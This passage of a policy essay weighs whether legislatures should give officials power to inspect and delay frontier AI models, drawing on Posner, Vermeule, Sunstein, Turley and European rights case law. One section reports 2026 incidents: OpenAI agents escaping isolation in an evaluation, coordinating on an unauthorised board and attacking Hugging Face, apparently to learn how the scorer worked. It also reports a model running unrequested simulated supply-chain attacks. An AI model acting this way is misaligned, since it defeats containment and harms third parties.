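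- Officials know more. Judges are generalists, and the independence that protects them from politics also cuts them off from information about new threats.
- Each emergency differs from the last, so precedents, which judges rely on, give them little help.

Posner and Vermeule accept that governments make mistakes, but see no good reason to expect those mistakes to lean systematically towards too much security, or to expect judges to correct them reliably. Lawson, who describes himself as a "notorious libertarian", sees no answer to their main argument.

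David Cole, a constitutional lawyer then at Georgetown University, argued in *No Reason to Believe* (2008) that there is good reason to expect executives to lean towards security. Voters blame them much more readily for an attack than for detaining the wrong people, who often belong to minorities or can't vote at all. Cole sees a constitution as a commitment that people make in calm times because they know what fear will tempt them to do. He also thinks critics of the courts underrate what judges achieve after a crisis. In *Judging the Next Emergency* (2003), he had argued that these later rulings limit what governments try in the next crisis.

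Cole's reply seems stronger on motives than on speed. A ruling that comes after the crisis may protect later detainees but does little for the first one. Posner and Vermeule would need evidence that officials under pressure err about equally often in both directions. A lack of proof to the contrary is weak support for near-total deference. They also question whether emergency powers outlast their emergencies, which should be checked against the historical record.

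This argument fits some AI powers better than others. If autonomous agents are attacking a hospital network, an official who must wait for a hearing may act too late. But a judge could review a 90-day delay in its first week. The claim that officials know more than judges is also weaker for AI than for counterterrorism. Intelligence agencies collect secret information about terrorist plots, whereas an AI developer holds most of the information about its own model. That is a good reason to allow inspections, but until they happen, officials may know little more than a judge.

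Deference also weakens a safeguard that supporters often promise critics, which is that a judge will have to confirm the agency's finding. If judges follow Posner and Vermeule's advice, they will confirm almost anything in emergencies, when officials have the most room to abuse the power.

### The incidents of 2026

Gardiner's last condition is that the threat must be realistic. In his work on climate uncertainty, Hopster finds that scholars of the precautionary principle agree on at least this requirement. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Supporters of granting the power can now cite events as well as warnings.

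The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

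The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found something similar in simulation. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with its anti-hacking filters switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people later install, in 29.2 per cent of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed such an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

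These findings are good evidence that agents built by a leading developer will take harmful steps that nobody requested, that isolation can fail, and that the developer may be slow to notice. They are much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. The breach killed nobody, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The attacks in the institute's test were all simulated, and the test left out a safeguard that OpenAI uses in the released model. Two models in one test don't establish a trend, and neither case is evidence about whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Someone who already thought a damaging cyberattack by AI agents was realistic should now be more confident of it, but would still need other evidence to conclude that AI agents could cause mass death.

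The Hugging Face attack also matters for deciding which power to grant. An order delaying the model's release would not have prevented the attack, because it began in a test before release. Inspectors with access to the test systems might have noticed 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, but only if they had been looking during those few days.

In September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Amodei sees unreleased models that most people don't, and slowing down could cost his company revenue, so his warning deserves some weight. But he also has a commercial interest in rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, and other executives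 disagree with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat.

Amodei's testimony isn't unqualified support for state power either. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* lists the disasters he considered plausible in his January essay. They include an AI that seizes power, individuals who create bioweapons, and autocratic states that use AI for repression.

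## The case for weighing both dangers without a default

Two rules of caution apply here, one against granting a power until its limits are proven and the other in favour of granting it because a catastrophe can't be undone. Each addresses a different danger, and a legislature that tried to obey both could neither grant the inspect-and-delay power nor refuse it. People who hold the third position conclude that caution can't settle the question and that legislators have to compare the two dangers without a default.

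### Caution in every direction

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) made this argument about health and environmental rules. He accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, which only allows regulators to act before they are certain. He objects to the strong form, which requires them to act against any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Applied consistently, the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing.

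One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, a limit of 50 parts per billion could lead to more than 100 deaths a year. Each year, a limit of 10 would cost over $200 million and might save as few as six lives. The tighter limit could also cause deaths, because expensive rules make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On the lowest estimate Sunstein cites, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the tighter limit could kill nearly 30 people a year. He doesn't endorse that figure, and other estimates go up to $50 million per death. Still, a regulator who must avoid every possible risk can't choose either limit, since both might lead to deaths.

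He thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took precautions, such as extra driving, that probably put some of them in more danger. Similarly, someone who has just read about the Hugging Face breach will think of agents escaping, while someone who has just read about officials threatening an AI company will think of delay orders as weapons, and each can sincerely claim to be the cautious one.

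The argument is weaker against a rule of caution that covers only catastrophes, because such a rule forbids every option only if every option could end in catastrophe. Sunstein himself later defended a rule of this kind. A supporter of the inspect-and-delay power could say that even serious abuse would fall short of catastrophe, and a critic could say that the AI catastrophe is too far-fetched to count. But both would then be making claims about how large and how likely the two dangers are, which is the comparison their rules allowed them to skip.

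### Vermeule's mature position

Vermeule (2012), in *Precautionary Principles in Constitutional Law*, applies the same criticism to constitutions. He reconstructs the case for withholding powers, then rejects it in favour of the "mature position", a phrase he takes from the economist Albert Hirschman. On this view, people who make constitutional rules should consider the risks of action and inaction together. He expanded the argument in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014), especially in the chapter *Optimizing Constitutionalism*.

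Vermeule borrows a formula from Jonathan Wiener, a scholar of risk regulation. A measure reduces a target risk, the danger it addresses, and may increase a countervailing risk, a danger it creates. The best measure is the one whose reduction in target risk most exceeds its increase in countervailing risk. Some abuse of power may therefore be worth tolerating. Vermeule finds this view in *Federalist* 41, where James Madison wrote that any power to do good involves a discretion that officials may abuse.

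Weighing both dangers doesn't require anyone to assign a monetary value to liberty. Rights violations can count as harms in themselves, and they can appear on both sides of the comparison. Weighing may even lead to a strict precaution in a particular case, if the evidence favours one. Vermeule only rules out adopting such a precaution after considering a single danger.

Wiener and John Graham, in their book *Risk versus Risk* (1995), classify countervailing risks by whether they are of the same kind as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. Suppose the inspect-and-delay power is meant to protect Americans from AI-assisted cyberattacks:

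| | On the same people | On other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of danger** | The delayed model would have helped American hospitals repair their software, and hackers break in first | The developer moves its work to a country without inspectors, and a model escapes and attacks systems there |
| **Another kind of danger** | Officials use delays to influence what models tell the American public about politics | Officials use a delay to ruin a foreign company whose founder criticised them |

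The table matters because a single total can hide who bears the burden, which was one of Jeremy Waldron's objections to the image of balance. Weighing both dangers doesn't by itself show whether that burden is distributed fairly.

### Precautions that fail, cost too much or backfire

Vermeule draws most of his objections to constitutional precautions from the founding of the United States. He argues that a precaution is futile if the people it restrains have strong reasons to ignore it and nobody has a reason to enforce it. When the Antifederalists wanted to ban peacetime armies, Alexander Hamilton replied that uprisings had already forced Pennsylvania and Massachusetts to keep troops, and that a government that feared an invasion would find an exception to the ban or break it. Vermeule doesn't claim that Hamilton was right, but he points out that the country adopted no ban and still had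 no regular standing army until after the Civil War, which suggests that the ban was unnecessary.

In the AI case, a legislature might refuse to grant the inspect-and-delay power, only for a frightened president to block a model under an old trade law. Judges might not stop him. Vermeule says that in past crises they often found "clear" authority in statutes that were far from clear. However, judges who read old statutes loosely in a crisis may read the 90-day limit in a new one just as loosely. In *A Fox in the Hedges* (2015), a review of Vermeule's book, the law professor Jonathan Turley makes the general point that Vermeule's own approach would have the same difficulty restraining presidents. The argument that withholding a power is futile is therefore also a reason to distrust written limits, including those that the power's supporters promise.

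Jeopardy means that a precaution reduces one danger but worsens others too much to be worthwhile. Hamilton argued that a country without an army would expose its property and liberty to foreign invaders because it feared its own elected rulers. Vermeule's modern example is *Noel Canning*, a case about President Obama's appointments to the National Labor Relations Board. The Constitution lets presidents fill posts without the Senate's consent during a recess. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that breaks within a session didn't count as recesses, partly because it feared that presidents would bypass the Senate. Vermeule objects that the court ignored the harm of leaving offices empty. Turley thinks that harm is exaggerated because acting officials usually do the work, though he concedes that the labor board lacked a quorum.

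Congress could create the same problem with AI. To keep a president from installing a loyalist, it might let only a Senate-confirmed agency head sign orders delaying a model's release. If the Senate then left the post vacant, nobody could order a delay for a dangerous model. Records of past vacancies would help show how much this matters, which depends on how long such posts stay empty and whether a deputy could act.

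Precautions against state power can also distract people from private power. Vermeule suggests that his opponents overlook how individuals and companies use property and contract rights to harm others, according to Balkinization (2022), a constitutional law blog. A developer that releases a dangerous model over its own staff's objections would be an example.

The charge of perversity, that a precaution causes the danger it was meant to prevent, is the most ambitious. Hamilton warned that if fear of a national army stopped the states from uniting, they would arm against one another, and every state would have a standing army and a stronger executive. Similarly, if Congress refused to create a national AI inspectorate for fear of abuse, the states might create their own. Companies would then face several sets of inspectors, each under a governor who might hold a grudge.

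Vermeule also applies the charge to safeguards. He argues that Bruce Ackerman's rule, which requires ever larger majorities to extend emergency powers, might lead legislators to grant those powers more freely because they would expect them to lapse. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, could have the same effect on the inspect-and-delay power. David Hume's advice to treat every official as a knave may also backfire if honest people avoid jobs where everyone suspects them. This would be a particular problem for an AI agency, since the engineers it needs could earn more at the companies it inspects.

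Perverse effects depend on long chains of events, and the evidence for them is thin. Vermeule suggests that checks on a president can cause so much gridlock that the public welcomes a dictator, as some scholars think happened in Latin America. He acknowledges the rival explanation that unstable countries are more likely to choose presidential systems. Research he cites suggests a roughly one-in-eight chance that term limits for leaders increase the risk of a coup. That possibility should be considered, but it is hardly a reason to abolish term limits. Turley points out that Hirschman catalogued futility, jeopardy and perversity as stock arguments against reform, and was especially scathing about perversity. Opponents of reform can still be right, but anyone who makes these arguments, for or against a power, should be able to show evidence of the effect they predict.

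Vermeule adds that precautions may be unnecessary because courts can deal with abuses as they arise. For example, the legislature could grant the power to order delays, and a company could challenge an order on its facts. This works only if the court rules before the company loses its market.

### Whether biased people can weigh

The main objection to the mature position is that real officials won't weigh the dangers fairly. David Cole's argument about voters suggests that executives will lean towards security. Officials may also overrate any danger that would justify enlarging their own powers, and a frightened public may let them. If so, telling everyone to weigh the dangers evenly will produce too many powers, and a default against granting them would correct the error. Sunstein accepts that a precautionary rule can sometimes counteract bias.

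Vermeule replies that biases can lead people to overestimate or underestimate either danger. Some judges fear subversive speech more than the evidence warrants, while others, with lurid past abuses in mind, have an excessive fear of the government. He calls that fear a "libertarian panic" when it spreads among the public. The same bias can also distort both estimates at once, as when an overly optimistic official underestimates the harm from regulating and the harm from failing to regulate. With AI, an official who wants a larger agency may exaggerate the danger, while a legislator who wants donations from developers may play it down.

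This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the biases on the two sides may not be equally strong. If security officials exaggerate threats much more than civil libertarians exaggerate abuse, a default against new powers would still improve decisions. Vermeule concedes that this defence of precaution is valid in principle, and says that everything depends on which biases decision makers actually have. He insists only that its defenders count the biases on both sides. The dispute therefore depends on whether the agencies that ask for AI safety powers have overstated past threats, and whether the critics' past warnings of abuse came true.

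Turley doesn't directly answer the point about biases on all sides. He objects that Vermeule never defines the risks or explains how to compare them, so whoever weighs them can hide a bias behind neutral-sounding language. He asks how anyone would measure the danger of censorship in *United States v. Alvarez*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. The harm from the lies was at least visible in particular cases, but the harm to free speech included everything people might not dare to say, which nobody can count. An AI agency's effect on what developers let their models output about the government would be just as hard to measure.

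Turley also thinks the growth of presidential power threatens the existence of the constitutional system, whereas Vermeule doubts that recess appointments could lead to tyranny. Each man's judgment matches what he already believed. Turley had testified to Congress against Obama's appointments and later represented the House of Representatives in a lawsuit against the administration. Vermeule had argued for years that courts should defer to the executive. Both scholars were well informed, but they disagreed about the size and the importance of the danger from the same appointments. This supports Turley's claim that weighing without measurements mostly reproduces the opinions of the person doing it.

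Turley would rely on clear structural rules instead, and he values the separation of powers for its own sake as well as for the harms it prevents. Fixed rules have an advantage because legislators can write them before anyone knows which company will be the target. But such rules also include judgments about risk, and the framers of the Constitution made theirs about armies and presidents, without having to decide whether officials should inspect AI training runs.

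### What weighing needs, and where it stops

Weighing both dangers without a default requires the same kinds of evidence from both sides. Critics have to show how much the inspect-and-delay power would add to the abuse officials can already commit. Supporters have to show how much catastrophic risk it would remove and compare it with other measures, because, as Turley says of speech laws, a government can often reduce the same danger by less harmful means. Both sides have to say who would bear the remaining harm and what would change their estimates. A forecast of catastrophe from people who haven't considered abuse would count for little, and so would a history of abuses that omits the attacks officials prevented.

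Weighing both dangers often leads to a compromise. In *Noel Canning*, Vermeule suggested allowing recess appointments in breaks of more than three days, or of at least about ten days. In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Obama's appointments, but five justices kept the power for longer breaks and presumed that anything under ten days was too short, except in very unusual circumstances. Turley finds that exception maddeningly vague. A comparable compromise for AI might be a two-week delay that only a judge could extend, though people would argue about what justified an extension.

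The position leaves open who should weigh the dangers. Vermeule says that judges could assess the risks themselves or defer to Congress, and that the choice depends on what each institution knows and what motivates it.

Weighing both dangers without a default also gives no answer when neither probability is known. Vermeule agrees that maximin can't help when both options might end in disaster, but we still wouldn't know the probabilities after rejecting it. Suppose the inspect-and-delay power would have between a 0.01 and 5 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and between a 1 and 30 per cent chance of leading to serious abuse. Depending on the true values and how much worse the catastrophe would be, the comparison could favour either side. Legislators would still have to vote, and the power wouldn't be granted without a majority. In practice, then, an inconclusive comparison leads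 to refusal unless the legislature adopts a different rule about which side must prove its case.

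## The case for a rights test of necessity and proportionality

Human-rights law avoids deadlock when a comparison of benefits and harms is inconclusive, because it puts the burden of justification on the government. To interfere with someone's right, a government must justify the measure in a fixed series of steps. A measure that fails any step fails the whole test, even if its total benefits might exceed its total harms.

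Two European courts have done the most to develop the test. The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, and the Court of Justice of the European Union applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Neither court binds the United States, but American law sometimes has its own necessity requirement, and one mattered in Anthropic's 2026 case against the government. The test already covers an AI safety power in the EU, where the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

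### The five steps

| Step | What the court asks | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a published law define the power clearly enough for people to foresee when officials may use it? | The government, mostly from the text of the statute |
| Legitimate aim | Does the measure pursue a permitted aim, such as national security or public safety? | The government states its aim, and the challenger may offer evidence of a different one |
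| Suitability | Does the measure help to achieve the aim? | The government, from tests, past cases or experts |
| Necessity | Would a less intrusive measure achieve the aim as well? | The challenger usually names an alternative, and the government explains why it would do worse |
| Proportionality in the narrow sense | Is the gain large enough to justify the harm to the right? | The government on the danger, and the people affected on the harm |

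This is the textbook order, but the Strasbourg court often combines the last three steps when it asks whether a measure is "necessary in a democratic society".

The legitimate-aim step seldom catches repurposing. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights admitted that governments have "a relatively easy task" in persuading it that their aim is legitimate, even when the applicant argues cogently that they had a different one. If the court accepts one of the government's stated aims, it usually moves on. So an agency that delayed a model because of the model's politics, but cited "catastrophic risk" in the order, would probably pass this step.

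The necessity step is the part of the test that differs most from the even-handed weighing Vermeule recommends. If private auditors would find the same dangers as government inspectors while learning less about a company's customers, the inspections fail this step even if they do more good than harm. But the alternative has to work as well as the inspections. If auditors would catch 95 dangerous models in 100 and inspectors 97, the inspections pass the necessity step, and the court has to decide at the last step whether catching two more models in every 100 justifies the intrusion.

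The test also exempts some protections from balancing. The EU Charter forbids any limit that destroys the essence of a right, and the Convention allows no exceptions to the ban on torture. This partly answers Jeremy Waldron's complaint that people weigh liberties that they shouldn't weigh. These exemptions give a developer little protection, since nobody thinks they should cover the right to release a model in March instead of June.

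### What judges required of surveillance

The most relevant rulings concern surveillance, where governments also ask for broad powers against rare disasters and also keep much of the evidence secret.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The judges accepted the aim of fighting serious crime and agreed that the records could help, even though criminals could avoid some of them by communicating in other ways. But the directive failed on necessity because it covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to crime. It also set no objective criterion for limiting how many officials could see the data, and didn't require a court or independent body to approve their access in advance. Almost all of this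 was visible in the text of the directive, so the judges didn't need evidence that any official had misused the records.

*Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) concerned a law that let anti-terrorism police secretly search homes and intercept messages with the justice minister's permission. Two employees of a watchdog group critical of the government challenged the law. They couldn't show that anyone had spied on them, but the European Court of Human Rights heard the case because people can't usually discover secret surveillance and the law's mere existence could affect their rights.

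The court then required "strict necessity" in two senses, according to the summary of *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* in Inimõiguste giid, an Estonian human-rights guide. The surveillance must be strictly necessary both to safeguard democratic institutions in general and to obtain essential intelligence in the particular operation. Any measure that fell short would be prone to abuse. Just Security, an American law and policy site, called the standard unexpected because the court's previous big surveillance ruling hadn't foreshadowed it.

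Hungary's police had to give the minister reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights held in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* that a duty to argue for necessity falls short of an assessment of it. The court also found that supervision by a politically responsible minister was not enough. According to the key paragraph reproduced in Police Human Rights Resources' *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, the law could reach virtually anyone, and people had no effective remedy afterwards.

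For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to let an agency head write a careful memorandum on why a delay is necessary and then sign the order herself. The memorandum would help a later court, but nobody outside the executive would have tested it before the model came off the market.

*Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) dealt with bulk interception, in which agencies collect huge volumes of messages and search them afterwards. The Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, did not ban the practice. It said that it would look at whether national law clearly defined eight things:

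1. the grounds on which officials may authorise bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which they may intercept a person's communications
3. the procedure for granting authorisation
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for passing it to others
6. the limits on how long interception and storage last, and when officials must destroy the material
7. supervision by an independent authority with power to correct breaches
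8. independent review afterwards, also with power to correct breaches

The headnote of the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* calls for "end-to-end safeguards" on interception, because the intrusion grows as officials move from collecting messages to reading them. Britain lost because its system lacked independent authorisation and had other fundamental defects. But the barrister Milford (2021) notes that the court gave governments wide latitude to choose what kind of interception they need, and less over its safeguards. A government that loses such a case can therefore keep the power if it adds the missing safeguards.

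The Luxembourg court has been stricter about which dangers can justify which measures. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it ruled that governments may not order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight even serious crime. They may do so temporarily to counter a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, if a court or independent body can review the order. This threat condition resembles the FRONTIER Act's requirement of an imminent catastrophic risk, although officials can act earlier if the threat need only be "foreseeable".

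### When the purpose changes

European data protection law also restricts repurposing directly. Its principle of purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Purpose limitation bears on necessity because a measure can only be necessary for a particular purpose. A passage quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* judgment links the two, and adds that an interference should be proportionate both to the danger and to the injury it causes. Wiretaps that are necessary to stop a bombing may be unnecessary for catching tax cheats, so the government has to justify the second use separately.

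Germany's Constitutional Court turned this into a practical rule in a 2016 judgment on the powers of the federal police. Before the police use data from intrusive surveillance for a new purpose, a court can ask whether the law could have allowed them to collect the same data for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. If not, the police may not use the data for that purpose. *La Quadrature du Net* similarly barred the police from using data retained for national security to prosecute ordinary crimes, and a 2022 judgment extended the bar to serious crimes.

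If the agency that holds the inspect-and-delay power collected customer records while looking for bioweapons, these rules would stop it from handing the records to immigration officers just because it already had them. But purpose limitation covers only personal data, and a list of security flaws in a company's model may contain none. Another rule would be needed to stop an intelligence service from exploiting those flaws.

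Purpose limitation also doesn't stop a court from approving wider purposes. In 2020 the Luxembourg judges allowed general retention of internet addresses to protect national security and fight serious crime. In April 2024, in another case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, the full court allowed it for fighting crime in general. The case concerned a French agency that traced people who shared copyrighted files. The judges required companies to store the addresses separately from other data, so that nobody could use them to reconstruct a person's private life, and they required independent review before the most revealing uses. This is arguably a sensible adjustment for a milder intrusion, but it allowed a type of surveillance to be used against file-sharing four years after the court had reserved it for much graver dangers.

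The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) finds a different weakness in *Big Brother Watch*. It reads the judgment as no longer treating access to data as "a separate and further interference" with privacy. If officials need to justify only one continuous process, it is easier to overlook when someone new gains access to data already collected.

Article 18 of the European Convention applies to more than data. It forbids governments to restrict rights "for any purpose other than those for which they have been prescribed". The court can apply Article 18 only together with a right that the Convention lets governments restrict, but it can find a breach even if the restriction was otherwise lawful. *Merabishvili* is the leading case.

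Ivane Merabishvili, a former Georgian prime minister, belonged to the party that lost power in 2012. The authorities detained him in May 2013, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the charges against him initially justified his detention. He said that in the middle of the night on 14 December, guards secretly took him from his cell to the chief prosecutor, who promised to release him if he gave information about a former prime minister's death and an ex-president's bank accounts.

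The court held that when officials have both a lawful purpose and a hidden one, the hidden purpose breaches Article 18 only if it is predominant, meaning that it really drove the authorities. The judges weren't satisfied that Georgia had detained Merabishvili chiefly to remove him from politics. But they held that the lawful purpose must remain the main one throughout the detention, and here it had not. By December the reasons for keeping him in custody had weakened, and the authorities were mainly using his detention to extract information.

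Some earlier judgments required "direct and incontrovertible proof" of a hidden purpose. Such proof existed in *Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), where a minister had endorsed a written agreement to drop charges against a media owner if he sold his company to a state-owned one. Officials rarely leave such evidence. In *Merabishvili*, the court dropped the special requirement and allowed circumstantial evidence. The standard is still proof beyond reasonable doubt, but strong inferences that support the same conclusion can meet it, and judges can draw inferences when a government fails to produce evidence that only it holds.

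Merabishvili had no direct evidence of the meeting, but his account was detailed and consistent, and a prison official who publicly confirmed it soon lost her job. Georgia claimed that its prison cameras had automatically deleted their footage after 24 hours, but a deputy minister had said that prisons kept it for a month. Investigators also failed to check phone records. From this evidence, the court concluded that the meeting had taken place. It was more cautious about the political context and did not accept ministers' hostile statements as proof of what had motivated the Georgian courts that detained him, especially since judges had released many of his colleagues on bail.

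A company under a delay order could use the same kinds of evidence. Suppose the agency delays the company's model on day 1 because of a real flaw, and the company fixes the flaw by day 30. On day 45, an official hints that approval would come faster if the model stopped criticising the president. The original order was lawful, but its main purpose may have changed. The company would want the date of the repair, notes of the conversation, and records of how quickly the agency cleared other firms. If the agency had lost its notes, a court could count that against the agency.

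Article 18 also protects people who aren't prisoners. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), prepared by the court's registry, lists breaches involving freedom of expression and property. It adds that a pattern of abuse against similar people can help to show the predominant purpose in a later case. If an agency punished several AI companies, such evidence would therefore help the fifth much more than the first.

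The same guide reports that applicants rarely invoke Article 18 and that the court has found few breaches. *When is a state's hidden agenda proven* argues that the test since *Merabishvili* lacks clarity and in practice raises the standard of proof, mostly to the applicants' disadvantage. They have to show that the hidden purpose is a fundamental aspect of the case, that it existed, and that it predominated. An agency with both a genuine safety concern and a grudge could pass this test if the safety concern was the stronger motive. Article 18 therefore covers less than what critics mean by repurposing, and it applies after the harm has begun.

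### Alexy's arithmetic

The last step of the test, balancing, is the hardest to apply consistently. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, has tried to give it a structure. Alexy (2003) contrasts balancing with subsumption, in which a judge decides whether the facts fall under a rule. His basic law of balancing is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He adds a law about evidence, which is that the more seriously a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual premises must be.

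The weight formula, which Alexy (2014), in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, defends, combines the two:

weight of the right against the aim = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, A₁ is how much the right matters in the abstract, and R₁ is how reliable the premises about the interference are. I₂, A₂ and R₂ are the same quantities for the aim, so I₂ is how badly the aim would suffer without the measure. Alexy scores seriousness as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). He scores premises as reliable (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the measure prevails if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the legislature may choose.

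Take an order delaying a model. Assume that the right and the aim matter equally in the abstract, that the harm to the company is certain, and that a catastrophe would be serious. The result then depends on the evidence that the order would help to prevent one:

| Harm to the company | Reliable evidence | Plausible evidence | Not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, such as a rich developer losing 90 days of sales | 0.5: delay | 1: legislature may choose | 2: don't delay |
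| Serious, such as a small laboratory going bankrupt | 1: legislature may choose | 2: don't delay | 4: don't delay |

Plausible evidence is enough for the legislature to let officials delay the rich developer's model, but not the small laboratory's. The government needs reliable evidence even to reach a tie against the small laboratory.

The formula also discounts fears of repurposing. Silencing a company would be a serious harm, but if a critic has merely plausible evidence that officials will use the order that way, the harm scores 4 × ½ = 2, the same as the certain loss of 90 days' sales. Alexy's law about evidence, taken literally, requires certainty only about the premises of an interference, but his formula applies a discount on both sides. A critic could reasonably object that officials control most of the evidence of their own motives, so a low reliability score may reflect their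 secrecy more than the weakness of the fear.

The numbers make some judgments explicit but obscure others. A cyberattack that kills a thousand people and a pandemic that kills a billion can both score 4. Alexy also uses a finer scale that runs up to 256, but it still has a ceiling. Reliability is also different from probability. The premises behind a well-documented one-in-a-million risk are reliable, so the judge has to account for its low probability elsewhere. *Una vez más*, a Spanish-language article on the formula, reports a consensus about the two laws but considers their mathematical expression open to serious criticism. Jonathan Turley's complaint about hidden bias applies here too, since two judges who disagree about whether a harm is "moderate" will get different answers from the same equation.

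In *Structuring balancing within rational standards*, Gorzoni applies the formula to a data-screening case. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on such screening in 2006 without any calculation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police had searched the records of large groups of people for possible terrorists. The court held that a general threat couldn't justify this, and that police needed facts pointing to a concrete danger. By the same reasoning, a general belief that AI is dangerous wouldn't justify delaying a particular model, though it might justify inspectors.

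### The inspect-and-delay power on trial

If a European legislature creates the inspect-and-delay power, a developer can challenge it by relying on its property rights and on the protection that the European Court of Human Rights has extended to business premises. If officials delay a model because of its answers, the delay also involves freedom of expression.

The computing threshold gives the power a fairly clear legal basis, since developers know how large their training runs are. "Catastrophic risk" needs a definition, and one as specific as that in Anthropic's draft would probably be clear enough. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a legitimate aim.

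To meet the suitability requirement, the government has to show that inspectors could recognise a dangerous model and that someone could use the 90 days to make it safer. *Digital Rights Ireland* shows that courts don't require a measure to work perfectly. Reviews of whether past surveillance programmes worked suggest that governments sometimes find even this standard hard to meet. Inspections may meet it more easily than delays, since the Hugging Face attack supports inspections much better.

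The government would have more trouble with necessity. The developer could propose independent audits, compulsory incident reports, or a release with the dangerous functions disabled, and officials would have to explain why each would leave more risk. They might have a good objection to audits if developers choose and pay their auditors. Their objection to a partial release would be weaker if the flaw affected only questions about viruses, and a 90-day ban on the whole model would then go too far. Under *Szabó*, the agency would have to show that both the power itself and each order were strictly necessary. A court might not insist on that standard, though, because it comes from secret surveillance, whereas the target of a delay order knows about it and can contest it.

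Inspections are easier to defend than delays on proportionality in the narrow sense, provided inspectors keep what they learn confidential. A delay needs better evidence the longer it lasts, which is a reason to treat 90 days as a maximum and to require the agency to justify any extension.

The power as it stands would probably fail the test because it lacks safeguards. It doesn't specify whether a judge must confirm the finding, who may see the inspectors' files, or when officials must destroy them. *Big Brother Watch* suggests adding independent approval, rules on sharing, time limits, outside supervision and review afterwards. With those changes, and with evidence that milder measures would work less well, a court could well uphold the power. The test turns much of the fear of repurposing into conditions for granting the power. It supports refusal if the government can't show that the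 power helps, if a milder measure would work as well, or if the legislature won't accept the safeguards.

### Deference, catastrophe and the law as written

Critics of the state doubt that judges will apply these steps rigorously when officials invoke national security. *Big Brother Watch* gives them some support. The judges called bulk interception "a valuable technological capacity" and recognised a legitimate need for secrecy about its use, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Bulk intercept of electronic communications violates right to privacy* (2021). The ruling also came eight years after Edward Snowden revealed the surveillance, when Britain had already replaced the law, and a startup can't wait that long to find out whether a 90-day delay was lawful.

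Defenders of the test can reply that judges don't need secret intelligence to see that nobody independent signs the warrants. Britain and Hungary both lost over safeguards like this. The reply is convincing about safeguards but much less so about whether the power works, because judges mostly accepted what the governments told them on that question. A fast hearing before a delay takes full effect would help with timing, unless the danger can't wait a few days.

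Catastrophe creates a different problem. A large enough disaster seems to justify whatever officials want at the last step, as it did under the old *Dennis* formula for speech. The earlier steps limit this somewhat, because the size of the disaster doesn't show that a given order would prevent it. Alexy's discount for weak premises helps too. But an enormous danger also weakens the necessity step. Officials can reject a less intrusive measure for being slightly less effective, and with millions of lives at stake even a tiny difference sounds decisive. To resist this, a court has to ask for evidence of the difference itself, such as a test in which government inspectors found dangers that auditors had missed.

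*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* reports a more basic complaint, that balancing deprives rights of the force they should have in law. Waldron would probably agree. Another common objection, from the opposite direction, is that judges who do the balancing themselves take over the legislature's job. Alexy's treatment of ties partly answers this, because judges who find the two sides equal let the legislature's decision stand.

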